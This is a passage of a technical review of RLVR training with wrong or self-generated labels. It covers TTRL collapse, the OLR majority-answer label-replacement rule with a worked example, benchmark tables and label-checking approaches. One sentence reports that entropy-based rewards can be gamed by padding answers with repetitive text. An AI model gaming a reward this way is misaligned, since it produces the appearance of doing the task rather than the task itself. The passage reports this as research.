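The proof treats each question separately, so it leaves out the benefit a question gets from the others in its batch. Wilson and colleagues examined 76 questions in one batch whose majority answer was wrong. The combined update still raised the expected reward under the correct label for 82% of them.

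This help did not prevent collapse in longer runs. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, Qwen3-1.7B-Base at first did at least as well with majority labels as with correct ones. Later, its accuracy fell while its majority reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

Collapse also depended on the number of questions. Over 600 steps, runs with 32 or 128 questions stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more declined. The model improved on the AIME and AMC after training on 32 questions whose majority answers were nearly all wrong. According to the paper, this is because training on a few questions changes the model only locally. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the collapse to a direction that the updates for different questions share. Removing that direction prevented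 the collapse, and adding it back caused the collapse. In extreme cases, a collapsed model gives the same answer to every question.

Average scores can hide such damage. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked accuracy on individual questions as three models trained with TTRL. Accuracy dropped on 21.6% of the questions, and the models newly learned to solve only 0.7%. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, accuracy dropped on 53.8% of the questions, yet the overall score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Lin and colleagues describe the affected questions as going from correct to incorrect, but that cannot be true of all of them when the model scored 52.1%, because at most 46.2% of the questions would have remained correct.

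Their defence, TTRL-Guard, tracks how often a question's majority answer changes. It reduces rewards while the vote is unstable, gives a small reward to common minority answers, and skips some updates once a contested answer has become dominant. It beat TTRL by 2.1 to 5.1 points on average, depending on the model. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes a stricter method that uses an answer as a label only when the consensus is strong, and also marks some answers as wrong.

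### The replacement rule

Unlike TTRL, OLR starts from the supplied labels. It relies on early correctness coherence, the early rise in correct majority answers on mislabelled questions. The procedure is as follows:

1. In each pass through the data, sample eight rollouts per question and record the majority answer and its frequency.
2. For about the first five passes, train on the supplied labels.
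3. After that, fit a straight line to the question's recorded frequencies, and find the answer that has most often been the majority.
4. If the line rises by more than 0.05 per pass and the current majority answer is also the historical one, use that answer as the label. Otherwise use the supplied label.

Suppose the right answer is 12 but the key lists 15, and the first six passes go like this:

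| Pass | Majority answer | Rollouts that gave it | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 of 8 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 of 8 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 12 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 of 8 | 0.750 |

With t for the pass and f for the frequency, the slope is

Σ(t − 3.5)·f / Σ(t − 3.5)² = 1.3125 / 17.5 = 0.075

This is above 0.05, and 12 has been the majority answer in five of the six passes, so 12 replaces 15 as the label. If the other two rollouts in the sixth pass ended in 15 and 9, the old label would have given the 15 an advantage of +2.65 and each 12 an advantage of −0.38. The new label would give each 12 +0.58 and the other two rollouts −1.73.

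The replacement may not last, because the published rule fits the line through the whole history and restores the supplied label whenever either condition fails. If the frequency of 12 stays at six in eight, the slope falls to 0.049 in the tenth pass and the label returns to 15, even though the model may still sometimes give that answer. If the frequency rises to 100%, the label also returns to 15 eventually, but by then no rollout matches it.

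The slope condition also excludes answers that the model gives in most rollouts from the start. If seven of eight rollouts give the right answer in the first pass and all eight do so afterwards, the line is too flat to trigger a replacement. Keeping the wrong label does little harm if it is inactive, but if it is active, a rollout that occasionally matches it can still train the model away from the right answer.

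### Scores at each noise share

The table gives average mathematics scores for Qwen3-4B-Base with OLR, using the same 800 questions and six tests as the earlier plain GRPO runs. Gains are in percentage points over those runs.

| Noise share | OLR, inactive labels | Gain | OLR, active labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.9% | +0.4 | 44.0% | +5.8 |
| 30% | 44.4% | +5.7 | 38.7% | +1.7 |
| 50% | 44.9% | +8.8 | 41.9% | +6.4 |
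| 70% | 38.9% | +2.1 | 37.2% | +2.2 |
| 90% | 37.4% | +1.2 | 25.1% | +3.4 |

OLR helped at every noise share, but not enough to make training work at 90%. With active labels at that share, the model finished only 0.3 points above its starting score of 24.8%. Few clean questions remain from which the model can learn methods that would also solve the mislabelled ones.

The large gains at 50% depend heavily on the settings. Yang and colleagues tried five other slope thresholds between 0 and 0.2. The gains at these averaged 2.7 points with inactive labels and 1.1 with active ones, compared with 8.8 and 6.4 at the chosen threshold of 0.05. With active labels, the two nearest thresholds, 0.025 and 0.075, gave at most 1.3 points. The length of the waiting period also mattered. With active labels, the score was 41.9% at the chosen length but 37.1% after either two or six passes. (The text gives the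 chosen length as five passes, but the results table gives it as four.) A method this simple should not have such a narrow optimum, so part of the main gain may be chance.

Larger models gained less from OLR. At 50% noise, it added 0.3 points for Qwen3-8B-Base with inactive labels and 1.2 with active ones. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the gains were 0.7 and 1.1 points. OLR still helped the 4B model when the training set grew from 800 to 4,000 questions, raising its score from 40.5% to 46.1% with inactive labels and from 37.8% to 41.4% with active ones.

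OLR adds almost no computation, because it counts rollouts that GRPO already generates. Training on 800 questions took about 3.8 hours on eight A100 processors with or without OLR.

### How accurate the new labels were

At 50% noise, the majority answer was right on more than 90% of the questions that met both conditions, and this figure later approached 100%. On the remaining questions, its accuracy stayed below 70% with active labels and below 80% with inactive ones. OLR selected over 40% of the clean questions and over 40% of the mislabelled ones. The accuracy figure for selected questions seems to combine these two groups, so accuracy could be lower on the mislabelled questions, the only ones where replacing the label can correct an error.

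Removing either condition made the selection about 20% less accurate and cost most of the gain.

| Version of OLR at 50% noise | Inactive labels | Active labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 44.9% | 41.9% |
| No slope condition | 38.3% | 37.0% |
| No historical majority condition | 36.9% | 37.2% |
| Plain GRPO | 36.1% | 35.5% |

Better labels alone do not explain the size of the gain. Yang and colleagues report that OLR cut active noise by about 30%. Even if this means 30 percentage points, a fifth of the labels were still wrong. Yet the model scored 41.9%, higher than the 38.2% that plain GRPO reached with only a tenth of the labels wrong. Either the changing labels help in some other way or scores vary a lot between runs. Repeating both runs with several random seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

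### Label-free methods and methods from classification

With half the labels wrong, TTRL averaged 36.9% in mathematics, slightly more than plain GRPO. Training on the labels with plain GRPO thus worked no better than training on the model's own votes. On the three tests outside mathematics, TTRL averaged 57.7%, ahead of OLR with active labels (53.9%) but behind OLR with inactive ones (61.0%).

Co-rewarding, which also uses majority answers to a rephrased version of each question, scored 36.6% in mathematics. *Co-rewarding* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, reports that the accuracy of its votes stayed stable, while the accuracy of plain majority votes fell sharply. Three methods that reward the model's confidence in its output, without any vote, scored between 17.3% and 20.6%, below the untrained model. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* suggests they scored low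 because repetitive text is highly predictable, so a model can raise an entropy-based reward by padding its answers with repetition.

Yang and colleagues also adapted methods from image and text classification, where researchers have studied wrong labels for much longer.

| Method at 50% noise | What it does | Inactive labels | Active labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence penalty | Discourages very confident predictions | 38.1% | 36.6% |
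| Label smoothing | Moves some of the target probability to other tokens | 37.9% | 35.1% |
| Small-loss selection | Favours examples with a low training loss | 36.6% | 18.1% |
| Random selection | Trains on randomly chosen examples | 38.0% | 34.8% |

Small-loss selection works in classification because a network usually fits correct labels before wrong ones, so an example that still has a high loss early in training is suspect. GRPO's loss, however, does not measure how well the model agrees with the label. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if every rollout has equal weight, the loss before an update is zero whether the label is 12, 15 or 31, apart from any KL penalty. If all rollouts in a group get the same reward, the reward part of the loss stays at zero throughout. As Yang and colleagues explain, a low loss often means that the model always or never solves a question, in which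 case the question gives no learning signal.

That explains why the model failed to improve, but not why it scored 6.7 points below the untrained model. Perhaps the selection also favoured questions on which nearly all rollouts matched a wrong label, and so kept the mistakes the model makes most consistently.

Another standard method estimates how often annotators confuse each pair of classes. It does not work for mathematics, which has no fixed list of possible answers.

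### When replacement makes labels worse

OLR's two conditions use only the frequencies of answers. If 12 were the correct answer in the worked example, the rule would still replace it with the wrong answer 15. This kind of error is most likely on questions that the model cannot yet solve. Suppose one rollout in eight reaches the right answer while the number making the same mistake grows from three to six. The correct label would give the one correct rollout an advantage of +2.65. After the replacement, that rollout counts as a failure and the six wrong ones receive the reward.

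Yang and colleagues prove that OLR tolerates more noise, but they assume that the model's most likely answer is the right one. When a wrong answer is the most likely, additional rollouts make OLR more likely to choose it as the new label. If OLR corrects a fraction Δ of the wrong labels, the noise share falls from ρ to ρ(1 − Δ), and the critical share rises from ρ_c to ρ_c/(1 − Δ). With Δ at 40%, the critical share of 37% from the earlier example would become 62%. This calculation does not account for correct labels that OLR overwrites.

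Zhu and Kang's labels would be a severe test of OLR because they were the model's own majority answers. OLR would usually keep such a label unless the right answer first became more common. Yang and colleagues instead created active wrong labels during training, using wrong answers from the model's current rollouts. If the wrong answer changed from pass to pass, as this description suggests, it was easier for the right answer to overtake than a fixed mistake in an answer key.

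*DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes a framework that stores corrections more carefully. The software compares a stable majority answer with the existing label. Between training runs, it writes accepted corrections to a new dataset, along with a list of the changes, so people can inspect them before the next run uses them.

### Checking labels before training

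Wang and colleagues note that detecting when the model's majority answer is confident but wrong generally requires outside information. A stronger model or a person can provide that information before training, unless the checker makes the same mistake. Zhu and Kang used re-checking with GPT-5 Pro to build a controlled experiment, but the same kind of check can clean an ordinary training set.

*DeepVision-103K* (2026), a paper on a dataset of image-based mathematics and logic problems, compares training on checked and unchecked data. Gemini-3.0-Flash checked 99,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers discarded 22,000 because of garbled text, mismatched images or answers that differed from Gemini's. After 200 training steps, the model trained on the checked set averaged 70.10% in mathematics, while the one trained on the unchecked set averaged 67.93%. The advantage on general tests was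 1.3 points.

The 2.2-point difference in mathematics happens to match the loss that Zhu and Kang's straight line gives for 22% noise. But Gemini must have failed on some hard problems whose labels were correct, so not every discarded label was wrong. The filter also removed unreadable questions, so the comparison measures more than the effect of wrong labels.

Human checking costs more, but it has produced larger gains where the data were worse. For example, Zhu and Choi's audited database questions brought a gain of 11 points, while the model-audited tasks in SWE-Gym brought less than three.

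A developer can also obtain a few trusted labels and let the model label the rest. *DE-Venus* reports that one such configuration, using only 10% of the labels, beat training on the fully labelled set. This saves annotation work but requires knowing that the chosen labels are right. None of these studies compares OLR with model or human checking on the same data or reports a cost per corrected label.
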